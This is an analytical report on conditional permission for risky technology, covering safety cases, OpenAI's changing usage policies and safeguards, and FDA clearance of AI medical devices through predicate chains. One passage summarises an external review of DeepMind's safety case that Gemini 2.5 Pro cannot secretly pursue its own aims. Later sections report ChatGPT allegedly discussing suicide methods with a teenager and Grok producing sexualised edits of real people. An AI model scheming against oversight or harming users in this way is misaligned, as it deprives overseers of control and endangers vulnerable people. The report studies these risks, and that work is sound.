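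The general point is stronger than the exact percentages. The right amount of evidence depends on what people lose if approval is refused, so it is hard to justify holding live transcription for deaf pupils to the same standard as software that sorts scholarship applications. But varying the standard gives officials more discretion. UCLA Anderson Review credits the FDA's flexibility with extending lives but calls the power to adjust standards for each drug "potentially unfair". Fixed error rates still influence newer methods. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on Bayesian trials, which can formally include earlier evidence, lists calibration to the conventional error rate as the first design approach, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

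### Safety cases

Drug regulators can draw on thousands of earlier trials, but for many AI uses nobody can give a credible estimate of p. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised the US standards agency NIST that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide whether a developer should release a model. They recommend setting limits on a model's capabilities, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. They also want developers of the most capable models to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

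A safety case for the pupil wellbeing chatbot might start with the claim that the chatbot is safe enough for pupils aged 12 to 16 in schools that have staff to answer its alerts. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the chatbot recognises pupils in danger and that somebody responds in time. It would support each one with evidence and explain why together they establish the main claim. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step in the argument, such as the possibility that the test set included no pupils still learning English.

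The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). UK safety regulation expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This can require more than the threshold rule does. A use with a 5% risk passes a 10% threshold, but if a cheap control would halve the risk, the developer should still add it.

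The British principle also helps where the possible loss is enormous. As L grows without limit, B/(B + L) approaches zero, so no finite amount of evidence would justify permitting a use with even a tiny chance of causing human extinction. Regulators can still ask whether the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but a developer could take them all and still leave an unacceptable risk.

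Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. Engineers rely on years of design decisions, not just crash-free testing, to judge an aircraft safe, and they keep updating the safety case until the aircraft is retired. If a developer writes the safety case just before release, it can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. The problem may be worse for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI system's risks can change with fine-tuning or a new setting.

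An outside review of a real safety case found more basic problems. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company said the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and used tests to show that it lacked the necessary abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case did not define "severe harm", although the company had elsewhere described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". The case was also unclear about whether it covered the model's tools as well as the model itself.

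The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss is the weaker example because it fell below the $1 billion minimum that the reviewers themselves set for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike update shows that ordinary checks can let a very damaging change through. The reviewers could find such weaknesses because Google DeepMind had published its argument, which they praised as unusually explicit.

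High confidence in a safety case can require even higher confidence in each part of its argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and a reader is 95% confident in each, the reader can be only 0.95^7, or about 70%, confident in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could help, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence about uncertain future events.

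Someone must therefore still judge whether the argument is good enough. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading AI companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Schuett and colleagues would probably accept numerical limits on test results, but they would not let an estimated probability of disaster settle the decision.

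### Rights and conflicts of interest

The threshold rule adds up gains and losses across people. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that this can mean weighing small benefits for many patients against devastating consequences for a few. Suppose software for school discipline saves 2,000 families an hour each but causes one student to be wrongly expelled. Someone who believes the student had a right to a fair hearing would not accept that any number of saved hours makes up for the expulsion.

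A framework's owner can respect this objection by first ruling out uses that violate rights, then applying the threshold to the rest. Schuett and colleagues similarly define "red lines" as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever precautions the developer takes. This approach also suits exclusions based on principle, which no test can lift. It works less well for accidents, because rights are more useful for judging what a product does by design than for deciding how often it may fail. Human teachers also expel students wrongly, and a rule against any risk of injustice would leave schools unable to discipline anyone.

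The people who supply the numbers may also want a particular answer. Suppose p is 8% and the true loss is 15 times the benefit. The threshold is about 6%, so the use should fail. If the vendor persuades the assessor that the loss is only nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 10% and the use passes. Officials can be biased in the other direction, because they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful product than for the absence of a useful one.

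Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, perhaps with doctors and industry representatives, could estimate how harmful each mistake would be, while the FDA alone makes the decision. A school scheme could similarly ask pupils and parents about L, have independent testers estimate p, and fix the threshold before anyone sees the results. It could also publish how far its decision depends on the disputed number. For example, at a p of 8%, permission is justified only if the loss is less than 11.5 times the benefit, so a parent who thinks the loss is 20 times the benefit would know to challenge the scheme's estimate of the loss.

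## Conditions attached to permission in AI companies' usage policies

When an AI company relaxes its usage policy, the same organisation estimates the risk, decides how much to accept and sells the product. It often permits a use it used to ban on condition that a filter, an identity check or a human reviewer is in place. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because it has done this several times and has often given its reasons.

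### The end of application review

In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers build products on GPT-3, an early language model. Before launching a product, a developer had to describe it to OpenAI and wait for approval. The main purpose was to make sure that the products were safe, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*. OpenAI dismantled the system in three steps:

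| From | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Join a waiting list for access, then wait for approval before launching |
| 18 November 2021 | Sign up without a waiting list, but still wait for approval before launching |
| 25 October 2022 | Submit the product for review, but launch at once if it followed the rules |
| 9 November 2022 | Follow the rules, without registering the product |

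OpenAI (2021) announced the end of the waiting list and credited better safeguards. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy records the two later steps. In the short period when developers could launch without waiting, OpenAI still asked them on its registration form for a screen recording of less than two minutes, and required them to send an ID for each end user.

The evidence for these changes was thin. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) quotes OpenAI's Peter Welinder describing the rate of misuse the company had identified as "really, really low", but gives no figure. Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some to promote dubious medical products and others to role-play racist fantasies. Both can be true, since tens of thousands of developers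 had used the system. But a company that looks less carefully will also identify less misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that many risks were hard to measure.

OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because it feared that people would generate long pieces of disinformation. It later tested this early control in a pilot that allowed longer texts, and found that the limits had little effect on violations. That is a good reason to drop a control, although OpenAI did not publish the numbers.

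OpenAI offered limited evidence when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. The forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that automated and manual monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction". A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of the apps it vetted. But developers could read the list of disallowed uses, and those planning one may never have applied, so the high approval rate doesn't show that the review was useless. A comparison of violations before and after the change would have been more informative.

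Monitoring can catch misuse that isn't apparent from the description a reviewer sees, such as people using a homework helper to write spam. But it starts only once people are using the product. OpenAI had sorted applications into categories by June 2022, so it could have kept advance review for the riskiest ones. Its current policy does something similar by requiring OpenAI's review and approval for national security and intelligence work.

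OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company now monitors requests to GPT-5 for hazardous information. Software sorts the requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI warns them, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off access. Companies that resell OpenAI's models also pass conditions on to their own customers. In *OpenAI mitigation requirements*, Databricks tells customers to log individual users, keep chatbots to a defined topic and have a person review any code before using it in production. OpenAI depends partly on these resellers to notice violations.

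### Filters for editing real faces

When OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL·E 2, an image generator, in April 2022, it asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the system also rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, to limit deceptive content.

In September 2022, OpenAI began to let DALL-E users upload and edit real faces, provided they had the consent of the people pictured. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), the company said it had improved its filters for sexual, political and violent content and built new ways to detect misuse. It also said users had asked for the feature, including a reconstructive surgeon who wanted to help patients visualise their results.

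The announcement, as PetaPixel quotes it, contains no error rates. OpenAI had published some figures in May, when users had created more than three million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the system had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That comes to fewer than about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images. But OpenAI collected these figures from a small group of trusted users while it was restricting realistic faces, so they are weak evidence of what a wider public would do with other people's photographs. They also exclude violations that the system failed to flag.

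Even an excellent filter can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit. Someone could place a teacher in a bar on a school night, and the image would contain nothing sexual, political or violent for a filter to catch. The teacher may never see the image, and PetaPixel found it unclear how OpenAI would enforce its consent rule.

OpenAI's current general policy has a narrower consent rule. It prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so an obvious cartoon of a colleague may be acceptable. OpenAI has also replaced part of a ban on biometrics with a consent condition. An earlier version of its policy barred developers from using biometric systems to identify or assess people. The current one prohibits facial recognition databases only if the people in them have not consented, though it still prohibits real-time remote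 identification in public spaces.

### Age checks for adult content

In November 2021, OpenAI banned adult content from products built on its models because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The company intended to allow acceptable uses in some of the banned categories as the system improved.

Four years later, in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out. The company planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026, and then shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo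 para adultos* (2026) reported.

The plan relied on software that predicts a user's age. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI introduced it worldwide in January, with the European Union to follow within weeks. If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

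Press reports made the error rates public. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% across all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million under-age users a week. If that rate held in ordinary use, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults, though not all of them would ask for erotic content.

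The rate for minors is the more useful figure. If one user in ten were a minor, software that labelled everyone an adult would be wrong about only 10% of users but would miss every minor. OpenAI could require stronger signs of adulthood before the software labels someone an adult, but this would put more adults in the restricted version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that some adults were already being put there, and that they worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age.

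Requiring identity documents from everyone who wants adult content would probably reduce errors in judging users' ages. But OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the account holder has passed the age check, so a teenager who borrows a parent's verified account would get the adult version.

An age check also works only if the company acts on the result. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, in which researchers posed as users of different ages. When researchers posing as children stated an age or school grade, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When they gave only hints, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation continued. None of the chatbots blocked the users they had identified as children, although the companies' policies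 exclude children under 13 (Google allows them with a parent's consent). The experiments don't measure how well OpenAI's software separates 17-year-olds from adults, and they ended in January, the month OpenAI rolled the software out worldwide.

Better age prediction would not have solved every problem with adult mode. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the feature, and some warned that users could form unhealthy emotional attachments, a risk that also applies to adults. The company now says it will do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats before it decides. In 2021 it was waiting for a better filter, but studies of attachment may take years and could show that no filter is enough.

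ChatGPT was already stricter than OpenAI's written rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI companies' terms as of November 2025. It found a general prohibition on sexually explicit content at Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, but not at OpenAI or xAI. A user who read only OpenAI's policy might therefore think ChatGPT would write erotica for adults.

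### Vetted access for security and biology

Security work is hard to regulate by banning types of request, because a request such as "Find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix a flaw or from a criminal who has stolen the code. OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that such restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith.

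Under this programme, which began in February 2026, security professionals can verify their identity and get help that the models might refuse other users. In April OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for people with more proof that they work in cyber defence, and offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

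Verified users are still banned from malicious use, such as stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. Verification gives them the benefit of the doubt when a request is ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that Codex Security, the company's tool for finding flaws in software, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that the models are useful to defenders, but it doesn't show that the vetting keeps attackers out. OpenAI doesn't say in either announcement how many applicants it has refused or how many verified users have broken the rules.

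An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. It may still deter misuse, because a person who has given a real name is easier to trace. But a dishonest employee can pass the check, and a criminal can steal a verified account, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring. It warns that it may limit access to the more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

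Individuals can join the security programme, but the biology programmes are for organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It offers select institutions a less restricted service and considers their governance, biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organisation and its proposed uses.

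A separate model for life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it left preview on 11 September and became available worldwide to eligible organisations, with published prices from 5 October. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model has two tiers with different biological safeguards, and OpenAI decides which one an applicant qualifies for.

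Requiring users to belong to an institution makes sense if the main danger is someone acting alone, because a laboratory has colleagues and safety staff who may notice misuse. But the requirement excludes capable people who don't work for one. OpenAI argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants clear criteria and automated checks to replace individual judgements. OpenAI still writes the criteria, however, and its staff review the applications in biology.

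### Human review of high-stakes decisions

OpenAI's earlier policy barred developers from making high-stakes automated decisions. Since October 2025, the policy has prohibited automating such decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, migration and law enforcement. The practical change may be small, since a decision that a person properly reviews is arguably not automated. But under the new wording, a company may clearly use AI to recommend which tenants to accept, as long as somebody reviews the recommendations.

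The rule on professional advice also changed. Under the earlier policy, a qualified professional had to review tailored legal, medical or financial advice, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI and its limitations. The 2025 version requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" for advice that needs a licence, and the clause no longer includes a disclosure requirement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found no material change to the policy in July 2026.

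Neither version cites any evidence that human review catches the model's mistakes. The mammography studies are a reason for doubt, because radiologists using the older software did no better than those working without it. The quality of a review also depends on the time available. An insurance employee approving 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. OpenAI's clause sets no minimum time and doesn't require a qualified reviewer. Anthropic's rule is stronger as written because it requires a qualified reviewer with the authority to change the result.

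OpenAI can see the requests that a customer sends to its models, but the review takes place later in the customer's office. OpenAI could ask for records of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overturn a recommendation, though the policy doesn't require this. A low overturn rate would be ambiguous, since the model's recommendations may be good. A better test, which the policy also doesn't require, would be to include some deliberately wrong recommendations in a trial and count how many the reviewers catch.

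Davidson and colleagues found that four of the five companies, all except DeepSeek, had special requirements for high-stakes uses. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic now promote products in areas that they treat with caution in their terms. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its services were not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. No doctor is present when people ask these questions, and it isn't obvious when an answer becomes advice that requires a licence.

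Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in the same month. The company promotes it for reviewing prior authorisations, among other uses. In a prior authorisation, an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. This use complies with Anthropic's rule if a qualified person really makes the decision, but patients have to trust the insurer that this happens.

### Permissions narrowed after harm

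Companies have also withdrawn permissions, particularly for minors. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* concluded that companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika posed unacceptable risks to people under 18. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. One concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025. His family alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

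In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to every user it identifies as under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Adults can still have such conversations within the general rules, so the company has withdrawn the permission only from younger users.

The new limits depend on the age prediction that had missed about 12% of minors. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or give a false age, and how often its alerts to parents fail. They also noticed that teenagers could make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which may encourage attachment even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings.

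Common Sense Media then tested ChatGPT for Teens and judged it an "unacceptable risk". Torney, who works there, said it behaved much like the previous version when it came to alerting parents, not acting like a friend, and helping with learning instead of just doing the homework. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) published these results on 7 October. If they are right, OpenAI had changed its rules for teenagers much more than it changed the chatbot.

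With image generators, the harm more clearly came before the controls. In late 2025 people began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Davidson and colleagues, writing in January 2026, cite at least 20,000 sexualised images since 25 December. xAI had said that it would suspend users who did this, but people did it anyway. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, the scandal led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. A filter that blocked such edits from the start would have protected people who didn't know that anyone had uploaded their photograph. The European Union now legally requires adequate safeguards against such images.

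### Who writes and marks the test

The companies' best argument for conditional permission is that a blanket ban treats legitimate and malicious users alike. This argument is most convincing when the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who receives it, as in security research. A company can also learn things from controlled use that it could not learn under a ban, as OpenAI did when it tested longer texts.

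Critics object that an AI company sets its own safety requirements, decides whether it has met them and profits from the decision. Common Sense Media complains that every AI company sets its own safety bar and that there are no broadly accepted standards for what "safe" means. OpenAI's record supports part of this complaint. The company announced that its filters and monitoring had improved but gave no error rates when it allowed face editing or ended registration. It could have published independent measurements of the share of harmful requests that got through and the share of legitimate requests that it blocked.

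OpenAI stopped its planned adult-content product after announcing it, which is some evidence to the contrary. But investors, who saw "relatively small upside", objected along with advisers and staff, so the decision doesn't show that the company would stop a more profitable feature with the same error rate.

Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. The Common Sense Media institute that tested ChatGPT for Teens has received money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, although Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence. The institute's harsh verdict on an OpenAI product suggests that the money did not buy a favourable result. The timing of the test was a bigger weakness. Torney and Radesky had no chance to test the product before OpenAI announced it, so teenagers had been using it for seven weeks when the institute published its results.

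## How one permission leads to others

OpenAI can let users edit photographs of real faces without having to grant anyone else a similar permission. But under US medical device law, once a device that doesn't need premarket approval is legally on sale, any company can name it as the predicate, or point of comparison, for a new product. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, it clears the new product, which can then serve as the predicate for another, and nobody has to compare that later product with the original device.

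### From breast cancer to heart disease

In 2017 QuantX, software that helps doctors assess breast lesions, entered the market through the De Novo route. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the ancestry of 98 AI devices that detect, diagnose or triage disease in medical images. One of the chains they found leads from QuantX to a heart test:

| Device | Date | What it helps doctors assess | Predicate |
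|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | 2017 | Breast lesions | None |
| Koios DS for Breast | July 2019 | Breast lesions on ultrasound | QuantX |
| EchoGo Pro | December 2020 | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound of the heart under stress | Koios DS for Breast |

Koios DS addresses the same disease as QuantX and, like EchoGo Pro, analyses ultrasound. QuantX and EchoGo Pro have much less in common, but the 510(k) process didn't require the FDA to compare them. The FDA cleared EchoGo Pro under a regulation for software that assesses "lesions suspicious for cancer".

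According to Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, the heart software had to exceed the AUC of its predicate, the breast software, which was 0.882. It scored 0.927. The AUC is the probability that software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The comparison shows little, because one disease may be easier to recognise than the other. EchoGo Pro detected 84% of the patients with heart disease, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 74% to 95%, which implies that the test included only about 45 such patients.

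The law requires a device and its predicate to have the same intended use, but a company can describe that use broadly. In 2024 the FDA cleared another product from Ultromics, the maker of EchoGo Pro. It screens people aged 65 and over with heart failure for amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. Its predicate detects one type of heart failure in adults over 25. In the summary the FDA published, Ultromics gives both products the intended use of "providing adjunctive information on the cardiovascular condition of a patient", which would fit almost any software that analyses heart scans.

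In these cases, companies claiming equivalence still tested their products. Ultromics validated the amyloidosis software at 12 US sites and three international ones. The maker of Koios DS tested it on scans from 900 patients, and doctors' AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.873 when they used it, according to Innolitics. The FDA can still refuse a product that performs badly, even if a loosely related predicate qualifies it for the easier route.

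Youssef and colleagues found a similar jump among devices that both detect and diagnose. OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures, was the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Eight later breast-cancer devices then claimed equivalence to Transpara. A company also used a fracture detector as the predicate for software that looks for collapsed lungs.

Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among the 67 triage devices, all of which descend from a product from the company Viz.AI. But the amount of drift depends on how one describes a device's function. Viz.AI's original product checks for signs of stroke, and fewer than half of the triage devices examine the brain, so the researchers apparently counted triage itself as the function.

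### Changes in technology and performance

A chain can also lead from conventional technology to AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain.

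More recent devices usually have AI predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) identified 141 different predicates for devices cleared in 2024, 91 of which used AI. The FDA had authorized 137 of these predicates through 510(k) and four through De Novo. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain could add four or five devices in a decade.

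A predicate without AI can be a reasonable choice. If software automates a heart-volume measurement that technicians used to make by hand, the manual method is a useful benchmark. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, objects more broadly that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. Two fracture detectors with the same purpose can behave differently because they were trained on different patients' data. Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a separate centre to evaluate it.

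Outsiders can rarely check how similar two AI devices are. Of the 98 devices that Youssef and colleagues studied, only one came with access to its training data. For 56, the public summary didn't explain how the company had established the correct diagnoses. FDA reviewers can see more than these summaries contain, so the gaps limit public scrutiny more than they limit the review.

The technology is still changing. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

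Performance could also decline along a chain even if the purpose and technology stayed the same. Suppose the original device detects 95% of cancers, and each successor passes if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five successors, sensitivity could fall to 85%, although no single comparison allowed a large drop. A fixed minimum, like the 90% in the skin-cancer order, limits this decline. Requiring each company to compare its product with the best device on the market would also limit it.

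### AI device recalls

Researchers often use recalls to judge whether 510(k) lets faulty devices through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.

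About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues estimate that only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Early recalls also make up a larger share of all recalls when many of the devices are new, since a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The result supports asking for clinical evidence, but it doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways.

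Many devices lack such evidence. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes research by George Siontis and colleagues on 903 AI devices, 56% of which had clinical performance studies available when the FDA authorised them. Siontis and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices, fewer than Lee and colleagues found, though Siontis's list ended in August 2024.

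Neither study shows that drift along predicate chains caused the recalls. A scanner that contains AI may be recalled for reasons unrelated to its algorithm, and Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components of the devices they traced.

Some evidence suggests that problems recur along a chain. *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty, 2023) describes a study of 510(k) devices in general. Devices were more likely than average to be recalled if their predicate had at least three recalls. That could mean that new devices repeat old faults, but it could also mean that some types of device are prone to recalls whatever their predicates. Technological differences between a device and its predicate were not discernibly associated with recalls, which is evidence against the idea that larger differences are more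 dangerous.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate. Equivalence is evidence that a new device is no worse than its predicate, so if the predicate is ineffective, the new device may be too.

Stricter review before sale doesn't guarantee fewer recalls. Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received FDA premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had serious recalls (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months. Mooghali and colleagues found few features of the devices or their trials that predicted a recall.

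*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result for 28,556 devices. Those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Almost three-quarters of the devices in Mooghali and colleagues' study were implants. A faulty implant can kill a patient, so doctors are more likely to notice and report it than a tumour that software missed. The higher hazard of recall therefore does not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous.

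A device's recall rate depends on how safe it is, but also on how it fails, how many people use it and how closely anyone monitors it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner. The companies may also sell more units or have more staff looking for faults. The study left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a faulty algorithm would look safer than one that announced the fault.

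Recalls are an even weaker guide to whether patients benefit, because a device that works as designed but helps nobody has no fault to prompt a recall. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that companies had tested only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised to see whether they improved patients' health.

### Changes approved in advance

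A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future versions of a product along with the current one. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their likely effects. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its fracture detector on images from a new X-ray machine and release the new version only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one in a fixed set of scans.

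The FDA can see the limits of such a plan before agreeing to it, whereas in 2017 it couldn't have known which devices would descend from QuantX. But it reviews the testing method rather than the results, and the manufacturer later runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed.

Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements that the FDA recommends, which include telling users about changes. They consider the low uptake a missed opportunity to improve devices.

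Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two teams probably counted differently, because if both counts were right, only 15 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans, even though the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024. Under either count, advance approval has so far expanded what is permitted much less than ordinary 510(k) clearance has.

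### Products that no longer need review

The FDA can also widen permission by changing which products it reviews. On 6 January 2026 it issued new guidance on decision-support software for clinicians and on wellness products. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, compares the new decision-support rules with those from 2022.

Under the 2022 guidance, software could avoid device regulation if it gave a clinician a list of treatment options, but not if it gave a single recommendation. The FDA now allows a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. It has also dropped its blanket exclusion of software that calculates a patient's risk. The clinician must still be able to independently review the basis for the recommendation, which may be difficult if a large language model made the recommendation.

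When a patient had only one sensible treatment, software could avoid regulation under the old rule only by adding a worse one. The new rule removes that requirement, but someone must now decide whether there is only one sensible treatment. If the company makes that decision, no FDA reviewer will have checked it for mistakes.

The FDA permits some of this software through enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce requirements that may still apply. It can reverse that decision without Congress changing the law.

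The new guidance for wellness products covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin. A company can sell one without FDA review if the device is only for wellness, doesn't guide medical treatment and doesn't pose risks that require regulation. If the readings resemble those doctors use, the company must validate them. The wearable may prompt users to see a professional but may not diagnose a disease.

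A runner and a patient with high blood pressure could buy the same watch and see the same reading, but if it is wrong, the patient may skip a pill because of it. Patients already make such decisions with ordinary consumer products, so reviewing every wearable would not remove the risk. There is also less evidence about a product outside device regulation, because it has no clearance summary and doesn't appear in device recall statistics.

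### Attempts to exempt AI devices

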